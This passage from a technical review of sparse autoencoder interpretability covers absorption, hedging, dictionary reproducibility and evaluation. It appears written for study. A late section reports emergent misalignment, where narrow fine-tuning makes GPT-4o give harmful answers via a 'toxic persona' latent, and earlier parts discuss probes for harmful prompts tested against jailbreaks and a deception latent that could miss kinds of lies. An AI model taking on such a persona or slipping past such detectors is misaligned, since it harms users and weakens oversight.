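The true absorption rate is probably higher, because this measure doesn't count partial absorption or cases where several latents share the absorbed feature. The measure also fails after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B; by then, attention has already copied the letter to the position where the model outputs its answer.

First-letter features may be unusually prone to absorption, since every word has a first letter and a latent for any particular word can absorb it. But absorption can happen whenever a specific feature always occurs with a general one. A latent for deception could similarly fail to activate on particular kinds of lie, and the texts that activate it most strongly would not reveal these gaps.

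### Hedging

Making the dictionary smaller reduces absorption but causes what *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls hedging. The paper shows that when two features are correlated and only one has a latent, training mixes part of the other into that latent.

In one example, a dictionary has a single latent for two features at right angles. The general feature s occurs alone on 30% of tokens and together with the specific feature n on another 10%. If the latent points exactly along s, it reconstructs the first group perfectly and leaves a squared error of 1 on the second, which averages 0.10 over all tokens. If it tilts about 17 degrees towards n, the error rises to 0.08 on the first group but falls to 0.45 on the second. The average drops to 0.07, so the tilted latent has the lower loss even though it represents s less accurately.

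A stronger sparsity penalty does not correct this tilt, because the tilted latent is active on the same tokens. When two features tend not to occur together, the latent acquires a negative component of the missing feature. When they occur together often but not always, a strong enough L1 penalty can prevent hedging. When they are independent, the latent is correct, but the decoder's bias term acquires the missing feature's direction.

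The true features of a language model are unknown, so Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso measured hedging by adding latents. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, added 64 latents to each, and continued training both the enlarged SAE and a copy without the extra latents. If the old latents had been hedging, they should lose the components that belong to the new ones. The researchers compared how far the old decoder directions moved along the new latents and along random directions.

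Hedging was much stronger in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer. It declined in larger ones but was still present at 65,536 latents, the largest size tested. In one case, a single latent added to a dictionary responded to CSS style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most along the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that web pages mainly use to link style sheets.

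Even the 34-million-latent dictionary for Claude lacked latents for many London boroughs, so every dictionary in use probably has some hedging. Widening the dictionary reduces hedging but increases absorption.

### Choosing the wrong L0

A dictionary with enough latents can still mix features if it activates too few latents at once. *Sparse but Wrong* shows this with synthetic data in which five features are each present 40% of the time, an average of two at once. One feature tends to occur with each of the others. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. With an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four features each acquired a component of that feature, even though training started from the correct solution.

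In a larger example with 50 features, the true L0 was 11. An SAE trained with an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the exact true features, also limited to an L0 of 5, had an error of 4.88. Someone who chose between them by reconstruction error at equal sparsity would pick the wrong dictionary.

An L0 that was too high did less damage than one that was too low. Some latents still mixed features, but many were correct, whereas an L0 of 5 affected every latent. Training that started at an L0 of 20 and decreased to 11 found the right features. Training that started at 2 and increased to 11 did not fully recover, probably because the mixed latents are a local minimum that training rarely escapes.

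For real models, the researchers suggest comparing the decoder directions with one another. If many latents contain a piece of the same feature, their directions overlap, so the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of latents should be lowest near the right L0. This method worked on the synthetic data, and on Gemma 2 2B it gave an L0 close to the one at which small groups of latents best detected labelled concepts. The researchers conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0. The evidence for a single correct value is weaker in language models than in the synthetic data, because nobody knows how many features are active in a language model on a given token.

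### Matryoshka and tree-structured dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2025, reduce absorption by nesting small dictionaries inside larger ones. The first 128 latents might form the smallest dictionary, the first 512 the next, and so on. Training minimises the sum of the reconstruction errors at every size:

‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where x̂₁ uses only the smallest dictionary and x̂ₘ uses all the latents. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains "starts with S" but not "snake". If the "starts with S" latent is silent on "snake", the smallest reconstruction misses both features and has a squared error of 2. If the latent is active with a value of 1, the error is 1. Absorption therefore has a cost that it does not have in an ordinary SAE.

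According to Martin-Linares and Ling, Matryoshka SAEs substantially reduced absorption and splitting on the SAEBench tests for Gemma 2 2B, while their reconstructions remained competitive. These SAEs were also among the best at detecting concepts with a few latents and at removing chosen concepts, but they require more computation because they make several reconstructions.

Hedging is also a problem, because the inner dictionaries are very narrow. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso noticed that hedging adds the specific feature to the general latent's encoder row, whereas absorption subtracts it. They therefore gave each dictionary size its own weight in the loss, so that the two effects could partly cancel. In a synthetic example with one general feature and three specific ones, a weight of 0.25 on the inner dictionary gave nearly perfect latents.

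The experiments on Gemma 2 2B used five dictionary sizes, from 128 to 32,768 latents. The largest had a weight of 1, and each smaller size had 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one, so the smallest had a weight of about 0.32. These SAEs did better than ordinary SAEs and standard Matryoshka SAEs on measures of splitting, concept detection and one kind of targeted edit. On a related test of removing spurious cues, higher weights on the inner dictionaries worked better, and the researchers could not fully explain the difference. A single weight per size cannot always balance absorption and hedging for every latent.

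Nesting also doesn't specify which latents belong together. Researchers often call one latent the parent of another if it is active on nearly all the tokens where the other is active. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) shows that this test is too weak. One latent with no clear meaning was active on about 20% of tokens and counted as the parent of most of the more specific latents. Another responded to words about time, such as "today" and "morning", but was also weakly active on political words, so it counted as the parent of a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat".

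They therefore train a linear probe to detect the child's concept and require both the parent's and the child's decoder directions to point partly along the probe's direction. Under this condition, the political latent no longer counts as a child of the time latent.

Cao and colleagues' Tree SAE assigns parents to latents during training. A child latent can be active only when its parent is, so a "snake" latent placed under a "starts with S" latent can't be active in its place. The latents form levels, and each level must improve on the reconstruction from the levels above it. When a child latent stays inactive for more than 10 million tokens, the training procedure can move it to another parent. Cao and colleagues report that Tree SAEs found many more coherent parent-child pairs than other SAEs, while doing as well or better on measures of absorption and splitting.

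But each latent can have only one parent, so "snake" can go under "starts with S" or "animals", but not both. When a child is active, its parent also counts toward the sparsity limit, whereas under absorption the parent stays inactive. The SAE is better at finding pairs partly because Cao and colleagues built it to satisfy the same two conditions they use to count pairs.

### Different dictionaries for the same model

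If SAEs found the model's own features, dictionaries of different sizes should agree, apart from rare features that the smaller ones lack. Leask and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* by moving latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, a technique called stitching. Some latents improved the smaller dictionary when added, which showed that it had been missing information. Others could replace similar latents already there.

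Leask and colleagues also trained SAEs on the decoder directions of other SAEs. These meta-SAEs often broke a latent from a large dictionary into a combination of latents like those in a smaller dictionary. For example, Chanin and colleagues cite earlier work in which a latent for Einstein broke down into parts for "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". Absorption would produce the "starts with E" part.

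This shows that the latents of a large dictionary are not necessarily the smallest units. The parts that a meta-SAE finds are not necessarily the true units either, because a meta-SAE has its own size and sparsity and can split and merge directions just as an ordinary SAE can. Leask and colleagues suggest that researchers choose the dictionary size that suits their task until someone finds a better method.

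Dictionaries of the same size also differ between training runs. In 2025, Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on Llama 3 8B with the same data but different random starting points, and only 30% of the latents recurred. At similar sparsity, a larger share of latents recurred in SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty than in TopK SAEs.

Delisle and Tan found that massive activations partly explain why many latents from one run don't recur in another. They counted a latent as recurring if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with some latent in the other run. In five models where a single direction held most of the variance, between 47% and 63% of all latents recurred. Only 5% to 11% of the 50 latents whose ablation raised the loss most recurred, although one would usually expect the most important latents to be the most reproducible.

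The dominant direction causes this because a TopK SAE can reconstruct it in many equally good ways. Suppose an activation is 10 times a unit vector v, and u is a unit vector perpendicular to v. One latent along v with value 10 reconstructs the activation exactly. Two latents with directions (v + u)/√2 and (v − u)/√2, each with value 7.07, also reconstruct it exactly, because their u components cancel. Both solutions have the same TopK training loss as long as there are latents to spare, and the choice of u is arbitrary, so each run can learn a different solution. An L1 penalty favours the single latent because its value of 10 is lower than the pair's total of 14.1.

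When Delisle and Tan added a small L1 penalty to TopK training on GPT-2, the share of the top 50 latents that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while L0 and the error outside the dominant direction changed by less than 1%. Removing the dominant direction before training also raised the share, to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models. But even then, only 44% to 68% of the whole dictionary recurred, so massive activations explain the instability of the top-ranked latents but not most of the rest.

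The disagreement between runs may be less serious than these counts suggest. Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), cited by Delisle and Tan, found that groups of latents from different runs largely span the same subspaces even when the individual latents differ. The stable latents also carried most of the information that mattered for reconstruction and prediction. Two runs might therefore contain much the same information but divide it into different latents, which is a problem for anyone who wants to explain or ablate latents one at a time.

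Martin-Linares and Ling tried to make latents more consistent by repeatedly training Matryoshka SAEs and keeping the latents that contributed most to the model's predictions. After seven rounds on Gemma 2 2B, 197 latents survived the last two selections. New SAEs that started with these latents' encoder weights improved on several SAEBench measures. However, each round copied and froze the selected latents' encoder weights, so the latents' survival is weaker evidence of consistency than finding them in independent runs would be.

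### When recovery is possible

In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derived a closed-form solution for SAEs. They conclude that SAEs generally fail to recover all the true features unless those features are extremely sparse.

Sparse features are probably easier for an SAE to separate because they usually appear alone. If 100 independent features are each present on 0.1% of tokens, about 95% of the tokens with any feature have exactly one. If each is present on 5% of tokens, that share falls to about 3%, and the SAE has to separate mixtures on almost every token. As a remedy, Cui and colleagues reweight the reconstruction loss to favour the underlying features over the mixed activations, which made latents more interpretable in their experiments.

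In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) ask the more modest question of when two training runs with unlimited data would agree. They require approximate agreement on both the dictionary and the latents' values on each activation, ignoring the latents' order and signs. Agreement on the dictionary alone is not enough, because two encoders with the same dictionary could report different concepts for the same activation. For example, three latents in a plane could have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The first two reconstruct the activation (2, 1) with values 2 and 1, while the first and third reconstruct it with values 1 and 1.41. Both solutions are exact and use two latents.

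A condition from the theory of compressed sensing, the restricted isometry property, rules this out. If D is the matrix of decoder directions and z is a list of latent values, it requires

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for some small δ and every sufficiently sparse z. In the example, subtracting one solution from the other gives z = (1, 1, −1.41), which has a squared length of 4 but decodes to zero, so the left-hand inequality fails. Checking every possible combination of latents in a large dictionary is impractical. Nelson and colleagues therefore require the property only for combinations that arise when they pool the active latents of two observed activations. They prove that the latents' values are then nearly identifiable, provided that other conditions hold, including low reconstruction error, enough data and a varied mix of latents that occur together.

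Their version of the last condition fits hierarchical features poorly. It requires that, for every latent, two random activations sometimes share only that latent. Without absorption, any two activations that share the "snake" latent also share "starts with S", so the condition fails. With absorption, they can share "snake" alone, so the condition can hold. Two runs could therefore agree perfectly on a dictionary that has absorption. Nelson and colleagues describe agreement between runs only as a prerequisite for finding the true features, not as proof of having found them.

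They also change the SAE to allow negative latent values. Ordinary latents cannot be negative, so dictionaries often contain pairs of latents that point in opposite directions. A single latent that can take negative values can replace such a pair. With this and other changes, their SAEs had lower reconstruction error and were more stable than standard TopK SAEs.

Trained SAEs may not reach the solutions that theory predicts. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 200 ReLU SAEs on synthetic data with 256 features in 64 dimensions. In most settings, some features occurred only with a partner, and theory predicts that the best solution merges such pairs. No SAE recovered all the features, and none merged a pair by Plascencia's criterion. The reconstructions were nearly perfect, but the latents mostly pointed far from any true feature.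 In one setting, inputs contained about 6 features on average but activated about 115 of the 256 latents. Training for twice as long changed almost nothing.

These results conflict with the clean absorption that Chanin and colleagues found in synthetic data. Their data had only four features, all at right angles, whereas Plascencia's features overlapped and more of them were present at once. Plascencia's SAEs were also far denser than the ones researchers use on language models, so these results are poor evidence against absorption in language models. But they show that knowing the minimum of the loss is not enough to predict what training will find. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* offers similar evidence, because its BatchTopK SAE recovered few of the true features.

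### Circles and curves

In the examples so far, each feature is assumed to be a single direction, but some features need more than one dimension. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues describe circular representations of the days of the week. The circle lies in a two-dimensional plane, and the position on it represents the day, so moving forward one day is a rotation of about 51 degrees.

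If a model represents the days of the week as seven evenly spaced points on a circle, an SAE can represent them exactly with one latent for each day and an L0 of 1. Each latent would have an accurate label, but none would represent the circle or the order of the days, so labelling the latents separately would miss both. Someone could recover the order by comparing the decoder directions, because neighbouring days would have a cosine similarity of 0.62 and days three apart would have −0.90.

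A quantity that varies continuously around a circle is harder to represent with single latents. If one latent is active at a time and the directions are evenly spaced, 7 latents leave about 6.5% of the squared length unexplained on average, 14 leave 1.7%, and 28 leave 0.4%. Each doubling cuts the error to about a quarter, so a larger dictionary can keep reducing it by splitting the circle into shorter arcs. Four latents, pointing in opposite pairs along two axes, would reconstruct every point exactly with at most two active. Training may find four latents or dozens for the same circle, depending on the sparsity setting and the size of the dictionary.

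The same applies to manifolds, which are higher-dimensional counterparts of curves that look flat at close range. Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe such curved representations in a language model. Nelson and colleagues describe an SAE as approximating a curved manifold with flat patches, each built from a small group of latents. They show that the patches can be reproducible if the data cover the manifold densely enough and the other conditions hold, so two runs could agree on the latents even though the boundaries between them do not correspond to anything in the model.

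## How well dictionary entries detect and explain behaviour

A latent's label comes from the texts on which the latent is active, so it may not describe what the latent does to the model's output. For example, Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after the words "In Turkey, people commonly speak". In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) ranked latents by how strongly their values were associated with the model's answers to such prompts. Setting the top-ranked latent to zero hardly changed the probability. Setting the 23rd-ranked latent to zero raised it to 0.403, although this edit changed the activation only a quarter as much. They chose the example after their main analysis, so it shows that a latent's rank can fail to match its effect but doesn't show how often this happens.

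To explain a behaviour, a latent should be active on the relevant inputs and affect the output. Researchers have tested both and compared latents with simpler tools that need no dictionary.

### Sensitivity to similar text

Sensitivity is hard to measure because someone has to decide which texts a latent should respond to. If that decision is based on the latent's label, a low score may only mean that the label is wrong. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, therefore work without labels. For each latent, they gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini 15 short passages on which the latent was active and asked for ten new passages of the same kind. The latent's sensitivity is the fraction of new passages on which it is active.

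They applied this to 2,061 latents from a Gemma Scope dictionary of about a million. Most latents did well, but of the 1,347 with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 were active on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth. To check whether GPT-4.1-mini was just writing bad passages, human raters compared new passages that had failed to activate a latent with real examples that had activated it. The raters judged 79% of the failures "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of other passages that did activate the latent.

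Wider dictionaries were less sensitive. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in Gemma Scope dictionaries with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million, so the share of missed passages roughly doubled. Tian and colleagues found the same trend in all seven types of SAE they tested, including Matryoshka SAEs. Absorption, which is also more common in wider dictionaries, would produce this pattern. Dictionaries with a higher L0 were somewhat more sensitive.

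These averages probably overstate how well the dictionaries perform, because the method excludes rare latents and those that need more context than a short passage provides. These exclusions removed 79% of the latents sampled from the widest dictionaries. A high score also doesn't show that a latent's label is accurate. If a latent labelled "harmful requests" is active only on requests about weapons, GPT-4.1-mini will probably write more requests about weapons, and the latent will score well.

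### Concept latents and function latents

Knowing when a latent is active still leaves open whether it has the same effect each time. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested this on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B by ablating the same latent in many contexts. For each context they computed

Δ = φ(x̂ without latent j) − φ(x̂)

where x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction and φ runs the rest of the model to get a score for every possible next token. Both terms use the reconstruction, so the reconstruction error does not affect the comparison. If a latent had one consistent effect, its Δ vectors would all point in about the same direction.

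One paper distinguishes latents tied to a piece of information, such as the country a city is in, from latents tied to an operation, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. It calls these "value-like" and "pointer-like", or "concepts" and "functions" in its title. The search for function latents used four tasks in which the prompt sets the rule. In one, the model sees a random sequence of words twice and must supply the word that followed it the first time. A latent qualified if it was active on at least 90% of the examples and on nearly all groups of related prompts. Each task yielded between 4 and 78 such latents, depending on the SAE.

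These latents affect the model's accuracy. In a task where the prompt assigns labels to groups of arbitrary words, Hoang and colleagues zeroed nine latents of a TopK SAE at the last position of the prompt and kept the reconstruction error in place. Accuracy fell from 100% to 18.4%. When they ablated nine other latents with similar frequency and strength, accuracy stayed at 93.6% on average. The targeted ablation reduced accuracy more than the matched controls did in all twelve combinations of task and SAE, though in one case accuracy fell by only 4.3 percentage points.

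The effects were nevertheless inconsistent in direction. The three SAEs had 239 function latents, counting a latent once for each task it was selected for. The analysis found no supported pattern for 159 of them and diffuse effects for 74. Only three pushed the output in one stable direction. This makes sense for an operation like copying, which has to raise the score of "apple" in one case and "car" in another.

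Concept latents were more regular, but not as regular as one might expect from their labels. Depending on the SAE, between 14% and 36% of those with enough data had effects confined to a few dimensions. Only 25 of 10,632 had a single stable direction. The shares depend on thresholds that the researchers chose, and all results come from one layer of one model. Even so, "France" can be a fair label for a latent whose removal shifts the model towards other countries in one sentence and other languages in another.

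### What discovery scores predict

Researchers often look for the latents behind a behaviour by correlating latent values with the behaviour across many prompts. Guo and colleagues show that these correlations cannot in general determine what editing a latent will do. Suppose an activation has two coordinates that are always equal on natural text, and the model uses only the second. The first coordinate then predicts the output perfectly, but changing it alone does not affect the output. More natural text would not show which coordinate the model uses, because the two never differ in it.

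Someone with access to the model's weights can use its gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes as the activation moves in each direction. The average effect of a small edit is approximately

α = E[Δ(H) · ∇F(H)]

where H is the original activation at all the edited positions, Δ(H) is the change the edit makes to it, and F is the model's log-probability for the answer. Let ρ be the change that a linear regression on the latent's final-position score predicts for the same edit. The gap between them has three parts:

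ρ − α = s + c − e

The term s arises because the regression fits a straight line to a response that may curve. The term c covers parts of the activation that vary with the latent but stay fixed under the edit, as in the two-coordinate example, and parts that the edit changes but the regression does not capture. The term e appears when the edit tends to be larger on prompts where the model is more sensitive. For steering, e is zero because the edit is the same on every prompt. For ablation, the edit depends on the latent's value on each prompt, so e can matter a lot, especially for latents that are rarely active.

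In experiments on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, a small push along a selected latent's direction typically had 3% to 5% of the effect that the regression coefficient implied. When single latents were ablated, the gradient predicted the correct sign in 91% to 97% of cases with a nonzero effect, while the regression did so in only 17% to 35%.

The regression's score is below chance partly because Guo and colleagues count a prediction of zero as wrong. The regression uses only the last token of the prompt, and for about a third of the selected latents in GPT-2 and the Gemma models, it predicted almost no effect when there was one. Nearly all of these latents were never active on the last token. Averaging over positions corrected most of these near-zero predictions, but the regression still overestimated the effects overall.

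The gradient estimate stayed fairly accurate when the researchers pushed the activation by the latent's maximum observed value, but at five times that value it was wrong by more than half for most latents. The Golden Gate Bridge demonstration clamped its latent at ten times the maximum, where a gradient computed on the original activation may be of little use.

### Detecting harmful intent

A practical test of a dictionary is whether its latents outperform existing tools on a useful task. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, tried to detect prompts that ask for something harmful. They trained classifiers on activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They compared an ordinary linear probe, which can use every direction in the activation, with SAE classifiers limited to a few latents, sometimes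 just one.

The researchers expected the SAE classifiers to do better than dense probes on unfamiliar prompts. A dense probe can pick up many incidental differences between harmful and harmless training examples, and a classifier limited to a few meaningful concepts should pick up fewer. They trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other datasets. The test prompts included jailbreaks (additions meant to get around a model's refusals) that were not in the training data. The researchers also made some harmful-looking prompts harmless, for example by asking the model only to find synonyms for the words in them.

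The linear probe's AUROC, the probability that it scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, was 1.0 on the training and validation data and above 0.999 on unfamiliar prompts. Classifiers with five or more latents were also nearly perfect on familiar data but did worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Single latents did worse still, although retraining the SAEs on chat data helped.

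Part of the gap comes from information that the dictionary loses, and this loss can be hard to detect on familiar data. When Smith and colleagues trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation, the probe's score fell by only 0.002 on familiar test data but by 0.048 on the unfamiliar prompts.

The comparison was slightly unfair to the SAEs. One of the best latents for separating the two classes responded to question marks, which led the researchers to notice that only the harmless examples contained questions. They removed this and other such differences before the final comparison. The linear probe might otherwise have relied on these differences, so it benefited from a correction that the SAE had helped the researchers make.

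In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison on 113 classification datasets under four difficult conditions: few training examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and a difference between training and test data. SAE classifiers won on some datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods did not consistently improve results. According to Smith and colleagues, the SAEs' advantage was confined to badly corrupted labels and perhaps very small datasets. The SAEs did better on simple concepts for which a single latent was highly relevant.

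Bricken and colleagues found that SAE classifiers had a slight advantage in detecting biology-related misuse when the classifiers used each latent's highest value across the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this method could beat a probe on a single token, but did not systematically beat probes that use attention to combine information from many tokens.

### Whether probing tests SAEs at all

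Sam Marks, a co-author of *Sparse Feature Circuits*, objected to the DeepMind team's interpretation, arguing that even a perfect dictionary might not help a sparse classifier generalise better than a linear probe. The experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few human concepts. If they don't, that is a finding about interpretability in general, and better SAEs would not change it.

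Marks also argues that a linear probe used only as a classifier is not an interpretability method, since nobody needs to understand its direction. If the probe outperforms interpretability methods, he concludes that the task didn't require interpretability. He thinks a fairer test would have people read the latents' labels and decide which ones a classifier may use. *Sparse Feature Circuits* did this with a classifier that predicted people's professions from their biographies but relied partly on gender. People identified and removed the latents related to gender, without needing training data that separated gender from profession. However, deleting gendered words from the biographies was later found to work well too, and Marks accepts that the task was easier than he had thought.

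A member of the DeepMind team replied that a slightly worse SAE classifier would have been acceptable, but the size of the gap suggested that the SAEs had not found the right concepts. In the published post, which is more cautious, Smith and colleagues say they are now unsure whether even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. They add that the model may not represent harmful intent as one basic concept, in which case the SAE could be working properly while the probe combines many concepts.

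The objection weakens the probing result as evidence about dictionary quality, but the linear probe is still the better tool for detecting harmful prompts. The DeepMind team also had reasons beyond this experiment for giving SAE research lower priority, including failures in steering and unlearning and the known problems of missing latents and absorption.

### Interpretability and steering

AxBench, which Wu, Arora and colleagues introduced in 2025, compares SAEs with other methods at detecting concepts and steering models towards them. It uses two Gemma 2 models and takes its concepts from labels of SAE latents. The best detection methods included difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activation on texts without a concept from the average on texts with it. For steering, asking the model in the prompt to include the concept worked best, followed by fine-tuning. SAEs were not competitive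 on either test. The other detection methods learned from labelled examples, while each SAE latent was chosen only by its automated label, so a poor label could lower the SAE's score even if another latent would have detected the concept better.

For steering, a language model rates each output from 0 to 2 on whether it expresses the concept (C), whether it follows the instruction (I), and whether it is fluent (F). The score is the harmonic mean:

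3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

An output rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. If any rating is 0, the score is 0, so a text that makes no sense scores 0 even if it mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, used this score to test whether more interpretable dictionaries are better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five architectures and six sparsity levels. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between the SAEs' interpretability and steering scores was 0.30. Ignoring ties, this means that in about 65% of pairs of SAEs, the more interpretable one was also better for steering, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

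The correlation was strongest, at 0.54, for SAEs with about 50 active latents per token, and was close to zero or negative for those with 520 or more. Average steering scores were low throughout, at 0.13 to 0.17 out of 2. When Wang and colleagues kept only latents that strongly changed the model's next-token probabilities, the averages rose to 0.29 to 0.40, which suggests that much of the difficulty is in choosing latents.

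They also report that the link with interpretability disappears after this selection, with a correlation of −0.07. But that figure relates interpretability to each SAE's percentage improvement, not to its final steering score. An SAE that starts with a low score can improve by a large percentage and still be poor for steering. The result therefore shows only that interpretability doesn't predict how much an SAE gains from selection. All of these experiments amplify latents, so they don't test ablation.

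### SAEBench and partly random dictionaries

In 2025, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues introduced SAEBench, a set of eight kinds of test, including automated interpretability and absorption. They used it to compare more than 200 SAEs and found that better reconstruction and sparsity did not reliably lead to better results on practical tasks.

One test of editing uses RAVEL, a dataset of facts about entities such as cities. For example, the model completes a sentence about Paris while the test replaces some latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". Training selects which latents to replace. A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts about the city, such as that its people speak French. The score averages success at changing the target fact and success at preserving the others. This edit transfers values from one entity to another, so it is neither an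 ablation nor ordinary steering.

High scores on such tests are good evidence for a dictionary only if bad dictionaries score low. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* first examines this with its 3,200 synthetic features. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered almost all of them and BatchTopK hardly any. The researchers then made some features thousands of times more common than others, as in real text. All four types of SAE they tested explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

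A dictionary can miss so many features and still reconstruct fairly well because some features occur far more often than others. In this data, the most common 8% of features make up about 55% of all occurrences, so a dictionary that captures only these can account for much of the variance.

In a real language model nobody knows the true features, so the researchers built dictionaries that were deliberately bad. They trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B but kept part of each one random. One version had random decoder directions, drawn to match the overall spread of real activations. Another had a random encoder, so that chance largely determined which inputs activated each latent. A third could adjust its decoder directions, but only within a cosine similarity of 0.8 to their random starting points. The results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 were:

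| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Probing with five latents | RAVEL score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Automated interpretability scores were also similar, at 0.88 for the SAE with the restricted decoder and 0.90 for the fully trained one. A single latent from a random dictionary can detect a concept fairly well because, among more than 70,000 latents, some will match it by chance. TopK's success on the synthetic data did not carry over here, since its partly random versions also came close to the trained one.

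No single random baseline matched the trained SAEs on every measure, so the abstract's claim that the baselines "match" them is too strong. The restricted decoder came closest on RAVEL, and the random decoder came closest on probing. Across three seeds for each setting, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing, and 20 of 30 for editing.

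The restricted decoder is also less random than it sounds. A minimum cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random starting direction lets a latent's direction turn by up to 37 degrees, so a unit vector can consist of 0.8 times the starting direction plus 0.6 times a learned direction at right angles to it. If the learned part points along a real feature, the latent's cosine similarity with that feature is 0.6, while two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The encoder is also free to learn. Such latents will almost never line up closely with true features, as the researchers rightly say, but they may still contain a good deal of learned structure. Tightening the limit to 0.95 left less room for this, yet the RAVEL score fell only to 0.68.

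RAVEL sometimes barely separates trained dictionaries from random ones. At layer 19 of the same model, the trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.51 and the random versions scored 0.49 to 0.51. An edit that changed nothing would also score about 0.5, because it would preserve all the other facts but fail to change the target. The test therefore offers little evidence that any of the dictionaries work at that layer.

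A score of 0.90 for interpretability or 0.72 on RAVEL doesn't prove that a dictionary has found the model's features, since a partly random dictionary can score about as well. The experiment does not show that trained SAEs have failed to find them. The researchers call their work a critique of how SAEs are evaluated, not a rejection of SAEs. They recommend that developers of new SAEs report how far their dictionaries outscore the partly random baselines.

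### Finding concepts nobody had labelled

Many of the unfavourable results concern concepts that were already named. A linear probe can be trained to detect such a concept directly, but it needs labelled examples, so it can't be used to find concepts that nobody has thought of. Peng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* that this distinction between known and unknown concepts reconciles the negative results with the cases where SAEs have been useful.

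*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that trains an SAE on numerical representations of texts, finds latents that predict an outcome such as how many people click on a headline, and has a language model describe what those latents respond to. Each description is a hypothesis that someone can test on new texts. An incomplete dictionary can still be useful for this, since one good hypothesis is worth having even if many others are missing. An inaccurate label also does less harm, because it will probably fail the test.

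The question-mark latent in the DeepMind experiment was a small discovery of this kind. Kantamneni and colleagues describe another latent that classified sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical about as accurately as the labels in a standard dataset, and it led them to find errors in those labels. But they could also find problems in datasets without an SAE, for example by reading the texts that a linear probe scored highest. SAEs therefore need to be compared with simpler tools on discovery as much as on detection.

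OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment is a stronger case because it connects a discovered latent to a change in behaviour. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers identified latents that became more active in GPT-4o after such training and tested them by steering. The most important, the "toxic persona" latent, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations reduced such answers.

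The researchers did not have to guess in advance that a persona was involved. The steering experiments also gave evidence that the direction affects behaviour, which a label alone could not provide. The experiments do not show that the dictionary is complete or that this latent is a unit the model itself uses. As with the Golden Gate Bridge latent, they also do not show what setting it to zero would do.

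## How an ablation changes the activation, and why the change spreads

Ablating a latent changes the activation only along that latent's decoder direction. Every later layer then computes from the changed activation, so the edit can alter outputs and other latents unrelated to the ablated latent's label.

### The edit with and without the reconstruction error

If e is the reconstruction error, the activation is

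x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b + e

To ablate latent i, the experimenter sets fᵢ to zero and adds up the remaining terms. With the error included, the result is

x − fᵢdᵢ

The latent's contribution disappears and everything else stays as it was, including whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct. On a token where the latent is silent, fᵢ is already zero and the activation doesn't change. If the experimenter leaves the error out, the result is

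x̂ − fᵢdᵢ = x − e − fᵢdᵢ

This edit also replaces the rest of the activation with its reconstruction on every token, whether or not the latent is active.

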